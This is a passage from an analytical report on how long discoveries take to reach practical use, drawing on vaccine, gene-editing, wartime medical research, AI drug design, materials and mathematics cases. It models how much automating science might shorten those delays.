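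Companies usually finish one phase of trials before paying for the next, because most candidates fail. In 2020, COVID-19 vaccine developers combined early phases, prepared the large trials while the first results were still coming in, and sent data to regulators in instalments. The large trials of both mRNA vaccines began on 27 July.

Manufacturers also built up production before they knew whether the vaccines worked. Suppose a factory costs $C$, the vaccine has a probability $p$ of success, and having the factory ready early is worth $V$. The owner wastes $C$ if the vaccine fails, so building early makes sense only if

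$$pV > (1-p)\,C$$

For a \$500 million factory and a 25 percent chance of success, $V$ has to exceed \$1.5 billion. Few companies could expect to earn that much from a few months' head start. A government could easily justify the spending, since the pandemic was costing the American economy alone tens of billions of dollars a month. The US government paid for much of Moderna's development and production. In July it also agreed to buy 100 million doses from Pfizer and its partner BioNTech for \$1.95 billion if regulators authorised the vaccine. Gross and Sampat compare this programme, Operation Warp Speed, to the wartime fission project, which had also built plants early and pursued several approaches at once.

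The virus itself shortened the trials. Like the heart attack trials described earlier, a vaccine trial has to wait for enough cases, which takes roughly

$$t = \frac{d}{n\,a}$$

where $d$ is the number of cases needed, $n$ is the number of people given the placebo and $a$ is the share of them who fall ill each month. (This ignores the few cases among vaccinated people.) If the trial needs 160 cases and has 20,000 people on placebo, it takes two months when 0.4 percent fall ill each month and twenty months when 0.04 percent do. Pfizer's trial, with about 43,000 participants, recorded 170 cases by mid-November, of which 162 were in the placebo group.

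A shortage of infections held back Zika vaccines. Researchers had candidates in human trials within months of the 2016 emergency, but the epidemic then faded, and a large trial had too few cases to show whether its vaccine worked. There is still no licensed Zika vaccine.

Britain authorised the Pfizer vaccine on 2 December 2020. A year later, more than half of the world's people had received a dose of a COVID-19 vaccine, but fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had.

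### A treatment made for one child

In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, with a gene-editing drug made only for him. He had severe CPS1 deficiency, in which the liver cannot clear ammonia and which kills about half of affected infants. His drug, a base editor, changes a single letter of DNA. The review *CRISPR Technology* reports that his doctors and their partners designed and manufactured it within six months of his birth. The delivery system and general method already existed, so the main new component was a short guide RNA that directs the editor to one mutation. *Two Classes of Protein Therapeutics* explains that the team still had to test the drug in cells, mice and monkeys before the FDA allowed its use.

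In the seven weeks after the first infusion, KJ could eat more protein and needed half as much medication. Another review, *In Vivo Base Editing for Neonatal Inborn Errors of Metabolism*, notes that one patient's experience doesn't show that the approach works in general. A year after treatment, the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia (2026) reported that he was walking and talking, but that the treatment "isn't a cure".

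The case proved that a team could make such a drug in six months, but it did not show that many patients will get one. CPS1 deficiency affects about one person in 1.3 million, according to *Building CRISPR-Based Gene-Editing Platforms for Personalized Medicine*, and a child with a different mutation needs a different guide. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia acknowledged that government grants and free contributions from several companies supported the work, so the case is weak evidence of what a health system would have to pay.

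Nearly a year after KJ's treatment became public, researchers were still preparing to repeat it, according to BioSpace's *Gene therapy leaders aim to help more Baby KJs with novel regulatory models*. EveryONE Medicines, which had hoped to sell individual treatments, had announced in March 2026 that it would close, reportedly because each drug would still need its own application to the FDA. The agency is trying to reduce this burden. Its draft guidance of February 2026 would let data from a few patients support approval for more, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA illuminates new approval pathway for bespoke gene editing therapies*. In October it proposed a framework for treatments that help different groups of patients with the same disease, according to Jensen (2026), in *FDA unveils guidance for ‘plug and play’ gene therapies*.

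Simpler applications won't solve the problem of reaching other organs. Lipid nanoparticles collect naturally in the liver, but the brain is much harder to treat. A six-year-old girl in China died in an experimental treatment that required doctors to inject hundreds of trillions of viruses into her spinal canal to carry the editing tools to her brain. The change to her genes did not kill her, according to the Lidovky.cz report *Čínský průšvih s genovou terapií. Experimentální léčba stála šestiletou Mei život*.

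### Evidence from 590 wartime contracts

Famous cases are a poor guide to how well crash programmes work on average, so Gross and Sampat (2025), in *The Therapeutic Consequences of the War*, collected all 590 research contracts of OSRD's medical committee, which cost about \$400 million in today's money. They judge the wartime results mixed. The malaria programme tested more than 14,000 compounds, but soldiers took atabrine, which had been on sale before the war. Chloroquine, a much better drug, came too late to help them.

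Military deaths from disease fell steeply, from about as many as deaths from injury in the First World War to 7 percent as many in the Second. This comparison overstates the effect of the wartime research, because the influenza pandemic of 1918 killed tens of thousands of American soldiers, and sulfa drugs were available before the committee existed.

To measure the longer-term effects, Gross and Sampat sorted 5.5 million scientific papers from 1930 to 1970 by subject and compared subjects with and without wartime contracts. In simplified form, their model is

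$$Y_{mt} = \beta_t D_m + \alpha_m + \delta_t + \varepsilon_{mt}$$

where $Y_{mt}$ measures the papers on subject $m$ in year $t$, and $D_m$ is 1 if the subject had any contract and 0 otherwise. The terms $\alpha_m$ and $\delta_t$ allow for some subjects always being bigger and for science as a whole growing, and $\varepsilon_{mt}$ is everything else. The estimate of interest is $\beta_t$, which shows how much the gap between the two groups has changed since 1930.

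The gap widened after the war and lasted for decades. It eventually narrowed to about 60 percent more research in new subjects and just under 20 percent more in established ones, according to NBER's *Long-Term Effects of the US Medical Research Effort During World War II*. The types of drug the committee had worked on also had significantly more new products in the 1950s and 1960s. Medical textbooks began to cover the subjects it had funded, but only after several years.

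The committee chose subjects that looked urgent and often promising, and some of them would have grown anyway. Established subjects were already growing before 1940, so part of their later lead may have continued that trend. New subjects have no earlier trend to compare with. The study is therefore better evidence that concentrated effort can open up a field than of exactly how much it adds. It also shows that much of the benefit arrived ten or twenty years after the spending, even though the programme was meant to produce quick results.

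### Do these cases only look fast?

The fast cases each had a specific goal and a test that would soon show whether researchers had reached it. A government or hospital wanted the result badly enough to pay before knowing whether it would work. Industry could adapt existing skills, such as fermentation. Users had to change little, since doctors already knew how to give injections. Radar, by contrast, needed trained operators and new tactics, and Gross and Sampat describe how OSRD sent scientists to the front to help soldiers use it.

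One objection is that these cases look fast only because people start the clock late. The table gives both versions.

| Case and endpoint | Counting from the discovery | Counting from the concentrated effort |
|---|---|---|
| Penicillin, military supply (1944) | 16 years (1928) | 3 years (1941) |
| Atomic bomb, first test (July 1945) | 6½ years (December 1938) | Under 4 years (October 1941) |
| Nuclear power, Calder Hall (1956) | Almost 18 years (December 1938) | – |
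| mRNA vaccine, first authorisation (December 2020) | 59 years (1961) | 11 months (January 2020) |
| Personalised gene editing, first patient (February 2025) | 13 years (CRISPR as an editing tool, 2012) | About 6 months (August 2024) |

The objection holds for mRNA and largely for penicillin, but it is weaker for the bomb, which was quick even counting from the discovery of fission. The late start also doesn't explain why the last stage was so much faster than usual. Before 2020, the fastest new vaccine was the mumps vaccine of the 1960s, which took about four years from the isolation of the virus. The COVID-19 vaccines took less than one year from an equivalent starting point. This was partly because companies can redesign mRNA vaccines in days, but AstraZeneca's vaccine used a different technology, and Britain authorised it in the same month as the first mRNA vaccine.

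People also forget the crash programmes that failed. Operation Warp Speed backed six main vaccine candidates, and American regulators had authorised two by the end of 2020. Merck, one of the world's most experienced vaccine makers, abandoned both of its candidates in January 2021. In 1984 the American health secretary hoped to have an HIV vaccine ready for testing in about two years, but none has been approved despite decades of well-funded research.

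The contrast with HIV suggests that a crash programme is more likely to work when researchers already know that a solution is possible and how to pursue it. Most people recover from COVID-19, so researchers knew that the immune system could defeat the virus, and they knew which viral protein a vaccine should target. Almost nobody clears HIV naturally, and the virus mutates so fast that antibodies against one strain often don't work against another. Backing many vaccine candidates at once helps much less against a virus like this, because they tend to fail for the same reason.

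## How much of the lag would automating science alone remove?

If missing knowledge accounts for 20% of a lag, making science ten times faster would shorten the lag by 18%. The saving could be well over half for a new drug, but it would be small for a technology whose spread depends mostly on old factories wearing out. Estimating the saving requires identifying what caused the delay at each stage.

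### What the delays consist of

The case histories point to six causes of delay. Each is some mix of thinking (work that people or AI can do with information alone), physical time (for building things, growing them or watching what happens to patients) and choice (someone could act sooner but doesn't, often for good reasons).

| Cause | Example | What it consists of |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Understanding a disease well enough to pick a drug target | Mostly thinking, with physical time for experiments |
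| Engineering and scale-up | Growing penicillin mould in deep tanks | Thinking, plus physical time to build and test equipment |
| Cost reduction | Cheaper lithium-ion cells | Thinking, physical time to make more cells, and buyers' choices |
| Replacement of capital and reorganisation | Factories laid out for electric motors | Choice, plus physical time to build |
| Safety evidence | Waiting for enough heart attacks in a drug trial | Physical time, plus society's choice of how much proof to require |
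| Neglect | Penicillin in the 1930s | Choice |

Automating science could greatly reduce the neglect of discoveries, even if no single project went any faster, because AI researchers could be cheap enough to follow up every odd result. Without its decade of neglect, penicillin's 16-year lag might have been about 6 years. But someone would still have to pay for the experiments, and AI researchers can't create a market for a material that nobody wants yet.

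Much of the time it takes to replace old equipment comes from owners' choices rather than physical limits, as it did when factory owners kept using steam power. Energy researchers disagree about how slow such changes have to be. Gross and colleagues cite Benjamin Sovacool, who argues that energy transitions can be quick and points to improved cooking stoves in rural China. They add the examples of Britain's switch from coal-based town gas to natural gas and Brazil's from petrol to biofuels. Grubler and his co-authors, who expect wider changes to take longer, reply that the quick cases mostly involved a substitute for an older technology, a technology already in use elsewhere, or obvious benefits to users.

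If Grubler is right, this stage depends largely on how many people have to act and what each gains. The International Energy Agency (IEA) mentions landlords and tenants, whose conflicting incentives hold back demand for proven building materials. A landlord who pays for insulation gets little back if the tenant pays the heating bill, and a scientific discovery won't change that unless it makes the insulation very cheap.

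### Adding up the stages

Suppose a lag consists of separate stages, one after another. If stage $i$ takes $T_i$ years and becomes $s_i$ times faster, the new lag is

$$T_{\text{new}} = \sum_i \frac{T_i}{s_i}$$

As an illustration, take an invented 40-year lag with 8 years of missing science, 7 of engineering, 10 of cost reduction and 15 of capital replacement and reorganisation. If science becomes ten times faster and nothing else changes, the lag is

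$$\frac{8}{10} + 7 + 10 + 15 = 32.8 \text{ years.}$$

That is a reduction of 18 percent. Even instant science would leave 32 years.

Computer scientists know this result as Amdahl's law. If a fraction $f$ of the work becomes $S$ times faster, the whole becomes $1/(1-f+f/S)$ times faster. In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, the turbulence researcher Karthik Duraisamy (2025) applies the law to whole fields. He guesses that AI could address 90 percent of what holds back pure mathematics, which would allow at most a tenfold speed-up. For commercial aviation he guesses 30 percent, because companies still have to test prototypes, convince regulators and replace fleets. That would limit the speed-up to about 1.4 times. He warns that these shares could change once AI passes some threshold.

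The saving is much larger when missing knowledge takes up most of the lag. For the typical new drug, making research ten times faster would cut the lag from 36 years (28 of research and 8 of trials and review) to 10.8. That estimate is too optimistic, because much of the research involves growing cells, breeding mice and other laboratory work. If half of the 28 years were physical time that AI couldn't shorten, the lag would still be 23.4 years.

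Real stages also overlap, which can make faster science worth either less or more than the simple sum suggests.

Speeding up science saves less time if engineering can start before the science is finished. Suppose engineering in the 40-year example can start after five of the eight years of science, which shortens the lag to 37 years. If science were ten times faster, engineering could start after half a year and the lag would be 32.5 years. That saves 4.5 years, compared with 7.2 when engineering has to wait for all the science.

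Faster science saves more time if research continues after the product goes on sale, as it did for lithium-ion cells. If half of the ten years of cost reduction is research that can also go ten times faster, that stage takes 5.5 years and the total falls to 28.3 years. For products that must become much cheaper before most people will buy them, faster research after the product goes on sale could easily save more time than faster research before it.

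### A delay does not shrink a surge

A constant lag delays the effects of faster discovery but doesn't make them smaller. Suppose every discovery takes exactly 30 years to reach use, and AI raises the number of discoveries from 100 a year to 1,000. For the first 30 years, 100 discoveries a year would still come into use, and after that 1,000 a year would.

Some discoveries reach use much sooner than others, so the first effects come from those with the shortest lags. If 5 percent of discoveries reach use within three years, and automation raises the number of discoveries from 100 to 1,000 a year, then 50 of each year's discoveries reach use that quickly instead of 5. The median lag stays the same, so it doesn't show this increase.

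More generally, let $F(t)$ be the share of discoveries that reach use within $t$ years, and suppose for simplicity that all of them eventually do. The number coming into use $t$ years after the surge begins is

$$N(t) = 100\,[1 - F(t)] + 1{,}000\,F(t) = 100 + 900\,F(t)$$

The first term counts older discoveries that are still coming into use, and the second counts those made since the surge. After three years, 145 discoveries a year come into use instead of 100. The number doubles once $F(t)$ reaches one-ninth, so the time to doubling depends on the lag of the fastest 11 percent of discoveries, not the typical lag.

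The fastest discoveries will probably be concentrated in certain fields. In *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* (2026), Alex Oettl, an economist at Georgia Tech, points out that AI can test software almost entirely on computers, while drugs and chips need physical tests. Oettl suggests that this is why software looks different from other fields. If the quick discoveries are mostly better programs, there could be many of them early on with little benefit to farming or medicine.

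The lag may also lengthen, because ten times as many discoveries would compete for the same factories, trial patients and investors. If discoveries rose from 100 to 1,000 a year but companies could develop only 200, the number of new products a year would only double, and the backlog would grow by 800 a year. Companies would presumably choose the best 200, so the value of what they developed might more than double. But users would get the full benefit of the extra discoveries only if the capacity to develop them grew too.

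### Benjamin Jones's model of research

The calculations so far have assumed that AI makes science ten times faster. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones 2025) examines what it would take to achieve that. Its model divides research into many tasks. People can do all of them, and machines, which include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI, can do some. A laboratory with a fixed budget gives each task to people or machines, whichever is cheaper, and spends its money to make the fastest progress.

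The rate of progress depends on an average over the tasks:

$$\text{rate of progress} \propto \left[\int_0^1 r(j)^{\theta}\,dj\right]^{1/\theta}$$

Here $r(j)$ is the output of task $j$, and $\theta$ sets how strongly the weakest tasks hold back the rest. With $\theta = 1$ this is an ordinary average, so high output at one task makes up for low output at another. Jones prefers $\theta = -1$, the harmonic mean, which also underlies Amdahl's law. In a talk about the model, *AI in Research & Development* (2026), he points out that if a team's productivity is infinite at half of its tasks and 1 at the other half, the harmonic mean is only 2.

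Labour makes up about two-thirds of research spending, and equipment, materials and buildings make up the rest. When $\theta = -1$, tasks that take a third of the budget also cause a third of the drag on progress. If machines did those tasks perfectly and for free, removing the drag would make progress 1.5 times as fast. Spending the saved money on the remaining tasks would multiply the speed by 1.5 again, making progress 2.25 times as fast in total.

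AI can go further by taking over tasks that people do now. If people keep a fraction $\rho$ of their current tasks and machines become infinitely productive at everything else, the limit is $(\tfrac{2}{3}\rho)^{-2}$. Jones also considers a case in which AI can improve only half of the non-labour tasks, because software doesn't replace equipment such as telescopes. The table uses his assumptions to extend that case to different levels of automation.

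| Human research tasks that AI takes over | Maximum speed-up if AI perfects all non-labour tasks | Maximum speed-up if AI perfects half of them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times | 1.44 times |
| 25% | 4 times | 2.25 times |
| 50% | 9 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 225 times | 18 times |
| All | No limit | 36 times |

Jones uses a tenfold acceleration as his benchmark for transformative AI. He finds that no AI, however intelligent, can reach it until AI takes over roughly half of human research tasks. Extending AI to more tasks therefore matters more than making it better at a few. At Karnofsky's science-automation milestone, however, human bottlenecks have nearly disappeared, and the remaining limits come from equipment and experiments.

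The limits could be lower than those in the table, because Jones assumes that extra money speeds up whatever tasks remain. A laboratory can buy more microscope time, but it can't make a mouse age faster. If money didn't help at all, each limit would fall to its square root, so a limit of 36 times would become 6 times.

In the 40-year example, making science 225 times faster instead of 4 times faster shortens the lag only from 34 years to just over 32. But if the number of discoveries rises in proportion to the speed, the same change increases it from 400 a year to 22,500.

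The accuracy of these limits depends mainly on $\theta$. Jones's preferred value comes from a study with Ahmadpoor that examined how team members' abilities combine in hundreds of fields of science and invention. That study compared people, so applying its result to AI is an extrapolation. With $\theta = -\tfrac{1}{2}$, automating a quarter of human tasks could make progress up to 8 times faster, instead of 4.

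Jones also argues from experience that economics has not sped up nearly as much as calculation, even though his computer takes a minute to do a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand. This is good evidence that calculation alone was not the main constraint, but weaker evidence of exactly how strong the bottlenecks are, because economists may also have moved on to harder questions.

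Another model has much weaker bottlenecks. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) divide research into four stages (generating questions, generating ideas, generating designs and testing) and multiply the stages' productivities. Making one stage ten times more productive therefore makes the whole process ten times more productive, and there is no upper limit to this gain. Agrawal and colleagues still expect slow experiments and clinical trials to hold back output, and they assume that human judgment will remain necessary at some stages for about the next decade.

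Which form fits better probably depends on what AI improves. If AI designs drugs that succeed in trials more often, the higher success rate multiplies the output, as in a product. If it only produces the designs sooner, the harmonic mean fits better.

Jones's multiples describe the initial jump in progress, which may fade if further improvements become harder to find. They also apply to one research area at a time. For the whole economy, he expects a "double bottleneck", because industries that improve slowly hold back average productivity even if others improve quickly. A tenfold acceleration in growth would therefore require AI to overcome the bottlenecks in most kinds of research.

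A much smaller acceleration would still matter if it lasted. In Jones's example, productivity growth rises from 1.8 to 2.6 percent a year, an increase of 44 percent. After 150 years, living standards would be about 50 times today's level, compared with about 15 times at the old rate.

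## What do AI's own discoveries and adoption show so far?

By late 2026, AI had helped design drugs that reached the last phase of human trials and had produced claimed proofs for hundreds of open problems in mathematics. No AI-discovered drug had full approval in the United States, and nobody had measured an economic effect from the mathematics. People have adopted AI tools unusually quickly, but measured gains are much smaller than the rise in use.

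### Rentosertib: a new target and a new molecule

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, an often fatal disease that scars the lungs. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to choose the drug's target, an enzyme called TNIK, and to design the molecule. Getting from the target to a candidate for preclinical testing took roughly 18 months, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. Insilico says in *AI Meets IPF* that its projects take 13 months on average to nominate a candidate, compared with 2.5 to 4 years for the industry. If that is right, AI saves about one and a half to three years per drug.

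*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the drug's phase 2a trial, in which doctors in China randomly assigned 71 patients to one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, and side effects were about as common in every group, according to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*. It also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a patient can blow out after a full breath. This rose by 98.4 millilitres on 60 mg a day and fell by 20.3 millilitres on placebo, according to *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*.

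That is a promising difference, but each group had only about 18 patients. The standard error of a difference between two groups of $n$ patients is

$$\text{SE} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

where $\sigma$ is how much the change varies from patient to patient. If $\sigma$ were 180 millilitres, the standard error would be 60, and the true benefit could plausibly be anything from about zero to 235 millilitres. Insilico also emphasises the best of three doses, and the best of three results is usually partly luck.

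The phase 3 trial, which should settle the question, will enrol 320 patients for 52 weeks each, according to Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026). With two equal groups and the same $\sigma$, the standard error would fall to 20 millilitres. Insilico Medicine (2026) reported that the first patient received a dose in September 2026 and that the trial's leader expects approval to take three to four years from the start of phase 3 "under favorable conditions". On that estimate, this last stage will take at least twice as long as the search for the molecule did.

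### Zasocitinib: a better molecule for a known target

Zasocitinib, a daily pill for psoriasis, is much closer to approval. Nimbus Therapeutics developed it with software that combines physical simulation and machine learning, and the Japanese company Takeda bought it for \$4 billion in 2022. The two main phase 3 trials had 1,801 patients, according to Fierce Biotech's *Takeda’s zasocitinib proves ‘top-notch’ for difficult-to-treat psoriasis in phase 3 update*. About 70 percent of patients on the drug had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks. Takeda says the FDA has accepted its application for priority review and aims to decide in the first quarter of 2027.

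In another phase 3 trial, zasocitinib completely cleared the skin of more than 35 percent of patients, over 2.5 times the rate for Sotyktu, according to BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*. Sotyktu is an older pill that acts on the same enzyme, TYK2. This is strong evidence that computational design can improve a molecule, but it doesn't show whether AI can find new targets, because TYK2 was already a known target.

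People also disagree about whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug. Ramy Farid, chief executive of Schrödinger, which makes the software, said the public hadn't heard about it "because we weren't calling it AI", according to Hindustan Times' *Biology Is Outsmarting Investors Betting Billions on AI Drugs*. The "first AI drug" could therefore arrive in 2027 or about 2030, depending on the definition. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) found that no drug discovered or designed by AI had full FDA approval as of October 2026.

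### Do AI-derived drugs succeed more often?

The best-known trial success rates come from Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), who followed drugs from AI-focused companies through the end of 2023. *Redefining drug discovery* reports that 21 of the 24 molecules that had completed phase 1 succeeded. The phase 2 success rate was about 40 percent, on an even smaller sample. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* gives a newer phase 2 figure of 45 percent.

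| Phase | AI-derived molecules, to end of 2023 | AI-native companies, 2026 | Industry averages for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 88% (21 of 24) | – | 40–65%, or 52% for 2011–2020 |
| Phase 2 | About 40% | 45% | About 40%, or 29% |

Whether AI-discovered molecules do better in phase 2 depends heavily on the baseline. Jayatunga and colleagues saw no advantage because they used a historical average of about 40 percent, but the same result looks good against the 29 percent that PYMNTS uses. The samples are also too small to settle the question. If four of ten molecules had succeeded in phase 2, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 74 percent.

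Better data would be valuable because the potential gains are large. At the industry's average success rates for 2011–2020, about 8 percent of the drugs that enter trials win approval. Raising only the phase 1 success rate to 88 percent would increase this share to 13 percent, and also raising the phase 2 rate to 45 percent would increase it to 21 percent.

The phase 1 advantage may not carry over to later trials. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* suggests that AI may be good at designing safe, well-behaved molecules without being any better at choosing targets. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites Bender and co-authors, who note that most AI programmes work on established biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. Insilico's co-chief executive, Ren Feng, said in September that AI-developed drugs had not yet shown a higher clinical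 success rate, according to City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026). He blamed the small number that have completed late-stage trials.

Some companies now use AI to predict trial results, which is closer to the main bottleneck. KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials* reports that BioinvestGPT, a Danish start-up, gave Reuters its forecasts for several large trials before the results were out, and that five of the first six were correct. Coin tosses would do at least that well 11 percent of the time, so the result is weak but interesting. If such forecasts held up over fifty trials, they would matter more than another tenfold increase in candidate molecules, because they would serve the same purpose as the better disease models that Scannell and Bosley called for.

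Drug companies' expectations are moderate. Hindustan Times reports that Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan thinks AI could cut average development time from 12 years to about 8 within a decade, and hopes it will raise the share of drugs that win approval from 8 to 12 percent. Together, these changes would produce 50 percent more approved drugs from the same number of trial candidates, about four years sooner on average.

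### Materials: many predictions, few samples

In 2023 Merchant and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a system called GNoME in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*. A neural network estimated the energy of candidate crystals, physics calculations checked the promising ones, and the results went back into the network's training. The test of stability was

$$E_{\text{crystal}} - E_{\text{best alternative}} \le 0$$

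where the second term is the lowest energy that the same atoms could have in any known material or mixture of materials. GNoME found 2.2 million structures that passed against earlier data, and 381,000 of them remained stable when compared with one another as well. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the structures.

A crystal can pass this test and still be useless or impossible to make. Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, examined the list and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Many were small variations on known materials, and thousands contained scarce radioactive elements. GNoME also assigned every atom a fixed place, but in real crystals similar atoms often swap places at random, so an ordered crystal listed as new may be a known disordered one.

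The same problem affected attempts to make predicted materials. In 2023 the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, reported making 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Leeman and colleagues (2024) re-examined the data and concluded that none of the compounds was new. In 2025 Microsoft researchers published MatterGen, which designs a crystal to have a requested property, and had one of its designs made. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt then argued that researchers had reported the compound in 1972 and that it was in MatterGen's training data.

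None of GNoME's crystals appears to have become a commercial product. That is weak evidence against GNoME, since Sony needed six years to turn a working set of battery materials into a product. The chemists' criticism is more serious because it suggests that GNoME mostly sped up the listing of candidates, and a shortage of candidates rarely delayed new materials.

### Mathematics: no factory, but a queue of proofs to check

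Mathematical results don't need factories or trials, so they are a rare example of AI research without most of the usual delays. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI had tried roughly 4,000 problems, so about one in eleven led to a published group of results.

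A day after releasing the manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them because one contained a sign error and the other two relied on it, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It also revised fourteen others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*.

About 42 percent of the main results come with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but worries about the proofs that nobody has formalised, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Even a Lean proof still needs a human reader. In September OpenAI had released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about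 the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code did not match the accompanying paper, though Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

So there is a lag even here, because people need time to check, understand and use the results. It may be short within mathematics. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that a disproof its model produced in May had already inspired further work by the company's next release that summer. That is far sooner than the three years research has typically taken to pass between universities.

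The route to economic use is longer, since mathematics mostly reaches patents through other fields. In late October, OpenAI announced what may be its most practical claim, a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which assumes that certain problems have no fast solution. If the hypothesis is false, better algorithms for databases and computational biology could exist in theory, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. Experts, including the computer scientists who proposed the hypothesis, are still examining the result.

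An algorithm that is faster in theory can be useless in practice. Suppose the existing method takes $1.3^n$ steps for a problem of size $n$ and a new one takes $2^{10\sqrt{n}}$. The new method is faster once $n$ passes about 700, but at that size both need more than $10^{79}$ steps, which no computer could complete. Finding a version that helps with problems of a realistic size would take further work.

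### How quickly people and firms have adopted AI

OpenAI said in February 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, about one in nine people in the world, a little over three years after its release. *This Time Is Different* (2026) traced three waves of AI through 4.8 million academic papers published up to 2024 and found that generative AI spread faster and more evenly across disciplines than deep learning or earlier language processing had. Researchers could use it without hiring computer scientists, and the teams that did so were smaller. Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that the share of new mathematics preprints that acknowledge using AI rose from 4 percent in April 2026 to 25 percent in August, though only 6 percent credited it with a substantial contribution.

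Firms have been slower to adopt AI. The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they use it. Until November 2025 the question covered only the use of AI to produce goods or services, and about 10 percent said yes. The bureau then widened the question to any business function, and the share jumped to about 18 percent, mostly because of the new wording. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share on the new question rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months. At that pace half of American firms would be using AI in about five years, although uptake often speeds up before the halfway point.

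The survey also counts a firm where one person drafts emails with a chatbot the same as a firm that has rebuilt its work around AI. Like an adoption lag, it measures first use, not intensity of use.

### Where the gains have got to

*The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 40 percent of companies with more than \$1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks), up from 27 percent a year earlier. But the share of respondents who reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent.

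Profit can miss a technology's benefit. If every firm in an industry cuts its costs by a tenth, competition may force them to pass the whole saving on to customers, leaving profits unchanged. The flat figure also counts how many companies see any effect, so it would miss a growing effect at companies that already had one. It is decent evidence that many companies have AI agents without a clear financial return, but poor evidence about productivity.

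Software offers a closer look, because researchers can follow the work from the first line of code to the user. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but releases by only 30 percent, with no corresponding rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*. Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of what would produce such a gap. If coding becomes 2.8 times faster and the whole process only 1.3 times faster, then the share $f$ of the work that coding accounts for satisfies

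$$\frac{1}{1 - f + f/2.8} = 1.3, \qquad f \approx 0.36.$$

The numbers are roughly what one would expect if writing code were a bit over a third of the work of producing a release, and the rest (deciding what to build, reviewing, testing) had not sped up at all. The fit is loose because 180 percent is the top of a range and more code isn't the same as faster coding. Downloads depend instead on how much new software people want.

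AI may be following electricity's path, but faster. People got access almost at once because they already had computers and the internet, but the larger gains would have to wait until firms reorganise. A chatbot that slots into an existing job may be like the first factory motors, which replaced the steam engine and changed little else. The ease that *This Time Is Different* documents would then explain both the fast uptake and the small gains.

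The gains may instead be small because current AI isn't useful enough for many jobs, which reorganising won't change. The productivity J-curve can't be used to tell this explanation from the more hopeful one, that firms still need to reorganise, because both predict weak figures at first. The software results lean towards the more hopeful explanation, because AI clearly sped up one step and the output got stuck at the next. The drug results lean the same way. Stronger evidence would be that firms which changed how they work gained much more than firms which only bought the tools, as happened with electrified factories. Neither McKinsey's profit figure nor the Census survey can provide that evidence.

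### AI that assists and AI that replaces

Almost all of these figures come from AI that helps people who remain in charge. In Benjamin Jones's model, speeding up a few tasks does little while people still do the rest, so one should expect modest gains at this stage, whatever happens later. An AI that could also review, test and release software would remove the limit that seems to have held releases to 30 percent. Retraining staff and redesigning jobs might also become unnecessary if new companies could start with AI doing most of the work.

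The evidence carries over better where the delay did not depend on how fast people work. More software releases did not bring more downloads, and there is no obvious reason they would have if AI had written all the code. Each patient in rentosertib's phase 3 trial takes the drug for 52 weeks, so an AI running the trial could recruit patients sooner but would still have to wait for them to finish treatment.

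## Is the automation of science a poor marker of transformation?

The automation of science is a weak marker of when economic growth will take off and how much it will rise. It is a better marker of whether AI will eventually transform the world and when some of the dangers will begin. Some critics of this marker, including many economists, expect large economic effects to come long after AI has such capabilities, if at all. Others expect AI to transform ordinary work before it can do all of science.

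### When, whether and how large

Suppose the milestone arrives in year $M$ and transformation follows $L$ years later, in year $T = M + L$. A known lag only moves the date. Someone who knew that $L$ was 20 years and expected the milestone in 2035 would expect transformation in 2055 with the same confidence.

An unpredictable lag does more damage. If the date of the milestone and the length of the lag are independent, the uncertainty about transformation is

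$$\sigma_T = \sqrt{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_L^2}$$

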